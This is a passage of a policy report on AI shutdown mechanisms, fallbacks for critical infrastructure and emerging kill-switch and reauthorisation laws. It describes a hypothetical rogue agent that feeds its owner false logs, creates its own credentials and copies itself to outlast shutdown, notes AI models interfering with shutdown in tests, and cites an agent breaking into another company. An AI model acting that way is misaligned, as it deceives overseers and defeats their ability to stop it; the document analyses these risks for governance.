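| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers that the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
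| 5 | Compel others to cut the network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, owner of the building | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a mid-sized company that licenses a model, retrains it as an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives its owner false logs, so monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks. It also creates new credentials for itself, which defeats the second rung. The third rung fails because the original developer has no control over the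 retrained agent or the machines it runs on.

The early rungs could also fail together. A developer might refuse or be unable to act, an attacker or the AI itself might control the monitoring, or officials might not agree in time that there is an emergency. A capable AI system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people responsible, so adding rungs does not necessarily make the ladder more reliable. Researchers have seen AI models interfere with their own shutdown in some tests, which is a reason to use switches that work without the model's cooperation.

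Backup power defeats a grid cutoff, the sixth rung, because data centres are designed to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries or flywheels immediately supply the computers until diesel generators start. This equipment responds to a loss of voltage in the same way whether a storm or a government order caused it. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Public records describe at least three such events in Virginia.

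On 10 July 2024, a failed component on a power line caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid, and 1,260 megawatts of it did not return for hours, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC found that many data centres switch to backup power after a set number of disturbances, typically three in a minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand.

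A similar event followed on 17 February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts its size at about 1,500 megawatts, though NERC's chief engineer said 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. In the largest event, on 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power. This time the data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes, according to preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion, published with Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

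The white paper describes the grid connections in its two events as severed. In 2024, however, NERC found that the data centres' own controls, not utility equipment, had disconnected them in response to a disturbance that the grid was already clearing. The events show that backup power works on a large scale and for hours, but they did not test a deliberate disconnection. To stop the computers as well, someone would have to switch off the generators and batteries inside the site, and an operator willing to let them in could have shut down the site at the fourth rung instead.

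The same events show how a sudden disconnection affects the rest of the grid. When demand drops suddenly, power stations briefly produce too much, and frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026, the first 2,970 megawatts to disconnect raised the voltage so far that another 1,099 megawatts of data centres switched to backup. A deliberate cut at one large site could have a similar effect on its neighbours. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant harm to reliability. The risk is therefore a reason to reduce the load in steps where time allows, but it hardly rules out disconnecting a site.

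Colgan and colleagues consider only US authority. They leave out controls built into the model and civilisation-wide emergencies, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. Their case for cutting power assumes that officials can identify the hardware and that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. Finding the hardware may be difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many small sites could be hosting the agent. The agent may also copy itself before a court issues an order, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes.

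Most failures in critical infrastructure would differ from the white paper's scenario. A grid company knows which AI system it uses, wants it to stop and can block its commands at the power stations. It has little need for the upper rungs, and its main difficulty is maintaining the power supply after the system stops.

### False alarms and misuse of the switch

Even a justified shutdown can do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it can break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. They add that the harm grows as people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before many people could build on either.

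Partial measures make false alarms much cheaper. Suppose that a real fault would cause harm of 100 if nobody acted. Restricting the AI to proposals costs 2 and prevents 70% of the harm. Stopping it costs 20 and prevents all of the harm. These invented figures give the following expected costs:

| Chance that the alarm is real | Carry on | Restrict | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 5% | 5 | 3.5 | 20 |
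| 30% | 30 | 11 | 20 |
| 80% | 80 | 26 | 20 |

Restricting the AI has the lowest expected loss once the chance of a real fault passes about 3%, and stopping it becomes the better choice at 60%. If a better fallback reduces the loss caused by stopping from 20 to 5, the threshold for stopping falls to 10%. A company with a good fallback can therefore stop the AI on much weaker evidence, which matters because monitors give uncertain warnings.

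In practice, Vermeer told Hall, companies have little incentive to use even a simple switch, because stopping brings operational costs and helps competitors. Rules set in advance would reduce the pressure on whoever is on duty, but few exist for the worst cases. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating such cases. Without such rules, even an ordinary software fault can go on for too long, as it did at Knight Capital.

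The switch also creates a security risk. If one command can stop the balancing AI at every utility that uses it, an attacker who steals the right credentials can disrupt all of them at once without breaking into any of their control rooms. A disgruntled employee of the provider could do the same. Separate switches for each region would limit the damage. The provider could also require two people to approve a broad stop while letting one operator make a narrow one, though the second person may be hard to reach at night.

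If any operator can reverse a shutdown within a minute, a malicious shutdown does little harm, but a compromised agent with an operator's login could also reverse a legitimate one. Requiring a physical key in the control room for restarts would keep them quick for staff and prevent software from triggering them.

Governments may also control shutdown switches. In 2024, two think tanks proposed building controls into AI chips to help enforce US export rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) objected that these would raise the cost of computing and make users in the United States and abroad fear that the US government could shut down their machines. Such chips would let a foreign government interrupt the service of a utility outside the United States. The objection is much weaker for a switch that the utility itself controls at its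 own power stations.

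## Laws and orders on shutdown and fallback

A utility that can stop its AI system may still have no fallback for running the service. Lawmakers could require one, and Montana came close to doing so in 2025.

### What Montana removed

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) required anyone who let an AI system control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return to human control. The deployer also had to maintain a fallback that would let the facility keep operating without the AI. State senator Daniel Zolnikov wrote the bill mainly to protect people's right to own and use computers from government restrictions. Legislators amended the bill before the governor signed it on 16 April 2025. The final wording is in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

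| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a critical facility, even in part | Only those that make "consequential" decisions or weigh heavily in them |
| Return to human control | Within a reasonable time | No duty |
| Fallback | Must keep the facility running without the AI | No duty |
| Review and testing | Annual review, plus testing | No duty |
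| Risk management policy | Must contain the fallback and a redundancy plan | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework |

The enacted law lets the deployer write its policy after deploying the system, when changes are usually more expensive. The deployer can also comply by using a plan it has already prepared under federal requirements. A grid company could probably meet the law with a document that discusses the risk of losing its balancing AI but provides no other way to balance the grid.

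The original version had gaps too. It set no time limit to define "reasonable", though an hour might be harmless at a water plant and disastrous on a power grid. It named no regulator and set no penalty, and a deployer planning a full shutdown only had to consider the disruption "as appropriate". Still, the duty to continue operations was demanding, since a company could not have met it with an off switch alone. The duty resembles the minimum remaining service in Han and Boyle's definition.

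MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an article by a company that tracks state legislation, describes the amendment as a softening but gives no specific reason for it. It does describe a wider retreat from AI regulation in the states that year. Legislators feared losing ground to China after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, federal policy had changed under President Trump, and several governors were already sceptical. Zolnikov said that "fear-mongering" was leading most states the wrong way and that the result was unfair to business, but he was talking about AI regulation in general. The cost to utilities may also have played a part.

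The rest of the act could make it harder to bring the duty back. Any government restriction on computing in Montana must now be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, a standard MultiState calls very difficult to satisfy. The legislature could pass a new law, but a state agency or county imposing a shutdown duty on its own would probably have to meet that standard.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

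A bill in the US Congress would regulate providers instead of deployers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. It has not become law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that runs a large AI system, offers it to others as a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. CISA could revise these definitions every year. The bill would not cover a grid company that only uses a model, and it probably would not cover a developer that publishes its model's weights but offers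 no hosted service.

Within 90 days of the bill's passage, CISA would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill would require CISA only to consider mandating a graduated set of gentler responses, which includes slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It could consider both and add no requirements. A provider with the four required ways to cut off a hospital would then comply even if it had no way to keep the hospital running.

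Even a strict rule on backups would address only part of the problem, because the bill does not regulate deployers. A provider can keep its earlier model ready, but it cannot start the fallback program or staff the control room of a grid company that deploys the model.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act once a "covered incident" has occurred. The order must be proportionate, and the secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event qualify:

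- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the AI system;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

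The last category could be very wide. One of the bill's examples is an AI system that acts against instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. Read literally, this could include a balancing agent that ignores an instruction once and does no damage. The category may also be too narrow, because the bill excludes events during structured testing. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so it could argue that the event that drew attention to the bill would not qualify. The government could answer that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test.

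A company that receives an order must preserve the model weights and operating records, tell users "to the extent practicable" how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied, which CISA then checks. The bill does not require the company to warn users before it acts.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Small or technical violations don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. A penalty of $20 million a day would total $7.3 billion over a year. A provider that earns more than this a year from a model could lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in penalties. The government could also go to court, which might matter more to such a company than the fine.

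A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department had to answer. A balancing system would normally send 2,016 sets of targets in that time. The grid would depend on its fallback throughout the appeal.

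### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026, California's government proposed a similar power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also have to develop independently verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

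Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This gives the state a narrower role than the federal bill, which would let the secretary act even if the company was cooperating. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, which is better evidence than a written policy.

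The value of that evidence depends on who checks it. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they keep getting work. The recommendations therefore include licensing auditors and having state officials consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own.

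The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. California law already sets a 24-hour limit when the threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly. Even 24 hours is far too long for a utility, and a report to the state does not warn the utility's control room. The governor's summary doesn't mention a duty to keep dependent services running during a shutdown.

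None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills starting on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

### The United Kingdom

British MPs proposed a shutdown power before the Hugging Face incident. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers close data centres in an AI emergency. The amendment's lead sponsor was the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs supported it.

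Under the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister could order a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system running in a data centre had contributed, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Large-scale disruption to essential services would count as catastrophic. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

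The exercises would test whether an operator can receive an order and carry it out safely. They would not necessarily show whether a hospital that uses the data centre could cope, because the hospital would not have to take part.

On 11 September 2026 the UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that cutting off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

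The government's argument is sound for a hostile system abroad, such as an agent that attacks British companies from foreign servers. It is much weaker when the danger comes from a model that British utilities have connected to their own equipment. If a faulty update makes that model send harmful commands, blocking it in Britain stops the harm there, even if the model keeps running elsewhere.

The government has sought a narrower power that could be used in such cases. Its proposals in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers order a provider of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's goods or services where they create a risk to national security. The wording is not specific to AI, but it could cover a hosted model, since that is a service. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and allow reasonable time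 for any required action. Ministers could also require steps to reduce the effect on the essential service.

Unlike the federal US bill, these proposals apply to the deployer, who can start a fallback. They would not require the deployer to prepare one in advance, though, and a "reasonable time" to remove a supplier may be months if no replacement exists. Ministers would also have to make regulations naming the organisations the power covers before they could use it.

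The government went further on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment meant to help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company uses its model.

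### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains more detailed duties than any of the American or British texts, but most of those relevant to shutdown and fallback do not apply yet. They concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to ignore or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A grid under load has no safe state, so a provider would have to interpret "safe state" as a handover to another way of balancing the grid.

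Under Article 15, providers may achieve resilience to errors and faults through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Because the article uses "may" in both places, a backup is one acceptable method but is not required.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaches the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to believe its use of the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. The act does not require the deployer to have another way of running the service during the suspension, so a grid company with no fallback could have to choose between breaking the law and risking a blackout.

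Another EU law, the cybersecurity directive NIS2, partly fills this gap. It requires energy companies, hospitals and many other organisations to plan for business continuity, including backups and disaster recovery, whether or not they use AI. It does not specifically require those that use AI to practise working without it. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law.

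It is also uncertain whether the balancing system would count as high-risk. The act's definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover the system. But the act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, an AI system might fall outside the high-risk duties because the grid cannot run without it.

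The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems in service by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A utility that installs its AI in 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, and would have a reason not to redesign it.

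Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had separate powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government had no kill-switch law in June 2026, but it achieved much the same result with export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed them on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model would find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them.

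Export controls let the department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under US rules, this can include giving a foreign national access inside the United States, so the restriction depended on users' nationality as well as their location. The department barred only foreign nationals. Roll Call reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

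The department lifted the controls later in June, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the order as part of a de facto licensing system, although the administration had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

An order aimed at some users removed the models from all of them because Anthropic could not tell which users the order covered. The federal bill's requirement that companies be able to suspend a particular account would not have solved this, since Anthropic could presumably do that already. An order can therefore be proportionate only if the provider has already collected the information needed to identify the users it covers, and checking every user's nationality would itself intrude on their privacy.

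Roll Call does not report a notice period for the order or describe how customers coped. Since the controls covered only two models, a customer that had kept its application working on an older Claude model could have gone back to it, but one that relied on features of the new models would have needed another supplier or a way to work without AI. Anthropic usually gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but this is its own policy and does not protect customers against a government order.

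A utility outside the United States is in a weaker position because export controls target foreign users. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that Britain also needs to reduce its reliance on foreign technology. If an American order shut off an American model used in British control rooms, a British minister could not turn it back on, because a kill switch only lets the minister turn models off.

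### Who should hold the power

These laws and orders regulate different parties, and none now in force requires a deployer to show that it can run its service without a particular AI system.

| Text | Who has duties | Fallback for the service | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's act | Deployers | Removed before passage | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers | A matter for CISA to consider | Bill before Congress |
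| California's recommendations | Developers | None in the official summary | No bill yet |
| UK shutdown amendment | Data-centre operators | No duty on customers | The government opposes it |
| UK orders on suppliers | Named essential services | Ministers could require steps to protect the service | Needs regulations before use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers | One acceptable way to achieve resilience | Applies from December 2027 |

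Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. They also cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, so politicians are under pressure to have some answer.

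Supporters of a government power argue that nobody else can be relied on to act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that the leading companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. A company also loses revenue when it stops a model, while much of the harm from leaving it on falls on others. Officials may also lose days if they have to find a legal basis after an emergency starts, as Colgan and colleagues concluded about cutting the electricity to a data centre.

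Speed is a good argument for government orders when an incident spreads across many organisations and no single customer can see the whole problem, but a poor one when the fault is on one grid. Under the federal bill, the secretary would have to establish that an incident had occurred, consult two other officials and send an order to the provider. In the meantime, the grid company could block the AI's commands at its own power stations. Government power therefore adds most when a provider cannot see what its model is doing or refuses to act, and California's proposal is aimed at providers that refuse.

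Officials can also be wrong. The June order followed a report about one way around one model's safeguards, and it took two models away from every user. Whether that was an error depends on how dangerous the method was, but the order harmed users with legitimate work either way. The British amendment would let the High Court cancel some emergency measures and award compensation. The federal bill provides for reconsideration and judicial review but has no provision for compensation. Compensating people for mistaken orders would encourage officials to choose narrower ones, though it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency.

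Political misuse is harder to guard against, because a dishonest order can use the same legal wording as an honest one. A government could threaten a company that had criticised it, or withhold a model from another country during a trade dispute. Roll Call's account does not suggest any such motive in June. Misuse would be riskier for governments if they had to disclose their orders and explain them. Under the British amendment, a minister who ordered a shutdown would have to report the reasons to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. The federal bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline. But under the UK government's plan for orders on suppliers, ministers could withhold their reasons and forbid the recipient to reveal the order if they considered this necessary for national security.

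Companies may also respond to new powers by holding back products. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that 7% of model releases were delayed or withheld in the UK, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulation for the delays and points out that defenders need the newest models to find security flaws. The figures don't isolate the effect of a shutdown power, which might deter companies less than frequent inspections would.

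Legislators could do more about the continuity-of-service objection than about any other. Suppose that 100 utilities and hospitals depend on one model, and that losing it causes 1 unit of harm to each organisation with a working fallback and 50 to each one without. Withdrawing the model causes 590 units of harm if 90 of them have fallbacks (90 + 500), but 3,530 if only 30 do (30 + 3,500). A fault expected to cause 2,000 units of harm would justify a shutdown in the first case but not in the second, even with the same law and evidence. A government that wants to be able to use a kill switch therefore has a reason to require fallbacks in advance, as Montana's original bill would have done.

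## Permission that expires unless renewed

Under reauthorisation, a company gets permission to operate an AI system until a fixed date, and the permission lapses unless somebody renews it. Unlike a shutdown order, the lapse does not require an official to act. If the grid company's permission for its balancing AI expires on 31 March without renewal, the company must stop using the AI, even if nobody has found a fault.

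When a permission expires unless renewed, the company has to show that its system is still sound to keep running it. If the permission instead continues until revoked, a regulator has to gather evidence against the system and defend its decision while the system keeps running. Expiry therefore helps when nobody is looking for a fault, or when officials are busy or reluctant to act. The drawback is that a missed deadline can stop a system that works well.

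### What a renewal scheme has to settle

A fixed term is not enough on its own, because AI systems change too quickly. If commercial models last 6 to 12 months, as the trackers cited by Kim suggest, a four-year permission could cover four to eight successive models. A scheme must therefore also list events that trigger an early review. For the balancing AI, these might include a new model, a serious incident, or a change from proposing targets to sending them. If the list is too long, every edit to a prompt will require a review, and staff may put off small repairs to avoid one.

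The evidence for renewal can range from a signed statement that nothing has changed to a fresh set of tests. Reviewers who repeat the tests from the first approval will probably miss whatever those tests missed. They would learn more from the incident log, a count of how often operators overrode the AI, and a recent demonstration that the control room can work without it.

Somebody also has to decide whether to renew the permission. The company's managers know the system best, but they bear the cost of stopping it. A regulator is more independent but may have few staff who understand the system.

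If the date passes with no decision, it matters who caused the delay. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies on time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps the old licence until the agency decides, so it doesn't lose the licence because of the agency's delay. The licence for the second reactor at Indian Point, a nuclear plant near New York City, reached its end date in September 2013, and the reactor ran under this rule for about five years before the regulator renewed the licence.

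Finally, a scheme has to specify how to wind down a system whose permission isn't renewed. Cutting off the balancing AI at midnight on 31 March could cause the same blackout as any other sudden shutdown. The company might instead start running its fallback alongside the AI 60 days before the permission expires. At expiry, the AI would lose the ability to send targets, and the company would have to shut it down within 30 days.

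### How long a hidden fault survives

Suppose that a fault arises at a random point in a term of length T, and that each review at the end of a term finds it with probability d. On average, the fault waits T/2 for its first review. Reviewers need an average of 1/d reviews to find it, so it survives for another 1/d − 1 terms after the first review. The expected exposure is:

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

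| Chance that a review finds the fault | Exposure with a four-year term | Exposure with a one-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 years | 7 months |
| 50% | 6 years | 18 months |
| 20% | 18 years | 4.5 years |

A shorter term helps only if the reviews stay reasonably thorough, and reviewers who work four times as often may look less carefully. If a four-year review finds 90% of faults, an annual review must find more than about 34% to reduce exposure. If every annual review is six months late, the real term is 18 months, and exposure rises from 18 months to 27 when each review finds half the faults (d = 0.5).

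The formula can also suggest a sensible term. Let c be the cost of a review, λ the number of faults that arise per year, and h the harm that a fault does for each year it goes unnoticed. If faults are rare, the yearly cost is roughly c/T + λhT(1/d − 1/2), which is lowest when:

T = √( c / (λh(1/d − 1/2)) )

With a review cost of 3, one fault every ten years, harm of 20 a year and d = 0.5, the best term is one year. If the review costs 12 instead, the best term is two years. A regulator who finds that reviews are four times as expensive as expected should therefore only double the term.

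This assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the tests cannot detect that kind of fault, d is zero and reviews will miss it however short the term is. Some faults cause an incident before the next review is due, which is a reason to hold early reviews as well as scheduled ones.

### EU certificates and who needs one

Certificates issued under the EU's AI Act expire. *Article 44*, as reproduced by the European Commission, limits them to five years for AI covered by existing product-safety laws and four years for AI on the act's own list of high-risk uses. The provider can ask for an extension, which requires a new assessment. The certificates are issued by notified bodies, organisations that governments have approved to assess products. A notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate early, unless the provider corrects the problem by a set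 deadline. It must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

Critical infrastructure is on the act's list, but AI used there normally needs no certificate. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only ones on the list that may need assessment by a notified body. Providers of AI safety components for critical infrastructure assess their own systems, a procedure called internal control. A face recognition system may therefore need reassessment every four years, but an AI system that protects a power grid has no certificate that needs renewing.

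The provider has to repeat its assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. The requirement doesn't cover cases where the AI stays the same but its surroundings change. A system assessed in 2028 could still be running in 2038, on a grid with far more batteries and solar farms, without a second assessment.

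AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for the product, which can involve an outside assessor called a notified body. But under the 2026 amendments (EUR-Lex), a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

The Commission could extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure without new legislation. It would have to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. This power renews automatically every five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects at least three months before the renewal.

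The grid company's system might not count as high-risk. The 2026 amendments exclude AI used solely for purposes like performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft guidelines add two tests, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and the government must have designated its deployer as a critical entity. The same AI would therefore be high-risk at a designated utility but not at a smaller, undesignated one nearby.

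In the draft's examples, AI that watches a grid for signs of instability is high-risk, and AI that forecasts demand is not, provided other equipment handles safety. A balancing AI seems closer to the first example because its failure could cause a blackout, but the European Commission says the examples are not exhaustive and may change.

Older systems are mostly exempt, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers will also have little to assess themselves against at first. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. That standard covers a provider's quality management rather than the performance of a particular system.

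### Two American schemes

US federal agencies need an authorisation to operate for their computer systems, whether or not the systems use AI. This would cover a federal power agency such as the Bonneville Power Administration, but not a private utility. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the procedure. Staff choose security measures to suit the possible harm, and assessors test those measures. A senior official then receives the results with a list of unsolved problems and a schedule for fixing them. The official either refuses permission or personally accepts the remaining risk and grants it, and can attach conditions and an end date.

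Federal policy used to require a new authorisation at least every three years. The framework now lets an official drop the end date if the agency monitors the system continuously. Reviews then happen on a schedule or after a significant event. This makes sense for security flaws, which appear too often for a three-year cycle. But without an end date, the permission continues until someone withdraws it, and that decision depends on the monitoring.

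The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles changes to medical AI differently. Since December 2022, it has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. For example, a company can retrain its scan-reading software on images from new hospitals and release it without a new application if the plan covers the retraining and the new version passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

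These plans speed up good changes but don't make permission expire, so a fault that neither the plan nor the manufacturer's monitoring detects can continue indefinitely.

| Scheme | Term | What forces an early review | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU certificate | Up to four or five years | Substantial modification | Notified body | Permission lapses |
| EU self-assessment for critical infrastructure | None | Substantial modification | Provider | Permission continues |
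| US authorisation to operate | Set by the official, or none | Significant change or incident | Senior agency official | Permission lapses if it has an end date |
| FDA change plan | None | Change outside the plan | FDA | Permission continues |

### Permission that a machine can check

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, January 2026) proposed a digital certificate for each use of a high-risk AI system, which a hospital, insurer or regulator could query automatically. The certificate would state where and for what purpose the system may operate, on what conditions, and until when. It would also carry a digital fingerprint of the evidence, so that any later alteration to the evidence could be detected. Regulators could suspend or revoke the certificate after an incident or a change beyond the approved scope, or if the evidence proved inaccurate.

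A system would get scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. It would have to reach the threshold on all five, so good accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. For critical infrastructure, the lower end of each score's margin of error would have to reach the threshold.

The proposal needs more work. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but approves a system only if the score is high enough, so read literally, it would reject the safest systems. Presumably a higher score should mean less risk. The fingerprint also offers less protection than the paper suggests. It exposes changes made to a report after submission, but a report that was false from the start would still match.

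Saparning lists power grids and hospitals among the first places to use the certificates. Under its plan, insurers would enforce them by refusing to cover uncertified systems. The certificate has no field for a fallback or a wind-down period, although a regulator could add these as conditions. Insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators could each end an authorisation, which would make both justified and wrongful shutdowns more likely. The paper provides a specification and a rollout plan but no working system.

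Digital certificates that expire are already common in other software, and an expired certificate can stop software that otherwise works. On 6 December 2018, millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data connection for most of a day. The equipment maker Ericsson traced the failure mainly to an expired certificate in its software. A certificate for critical AI should therefore trigger repeated warnings and then a handover, rather than an immediate stop.

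Other proposals would build the expiry date into the chips. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024) describes chips that work only with an unused licence from a regulator. The regulator signs the licence with a secret key, and the chip's firmware (its built-in software) checks the signature. Once the licence runs out, the owner has to obtain another. Petrie argues that manufacturers could add this to some existing chips through an update within about a year, though an attacker with physical access might defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), also by Petrie, proposes thousands of separate checking circuits on each chip, which would be much harder to disable.

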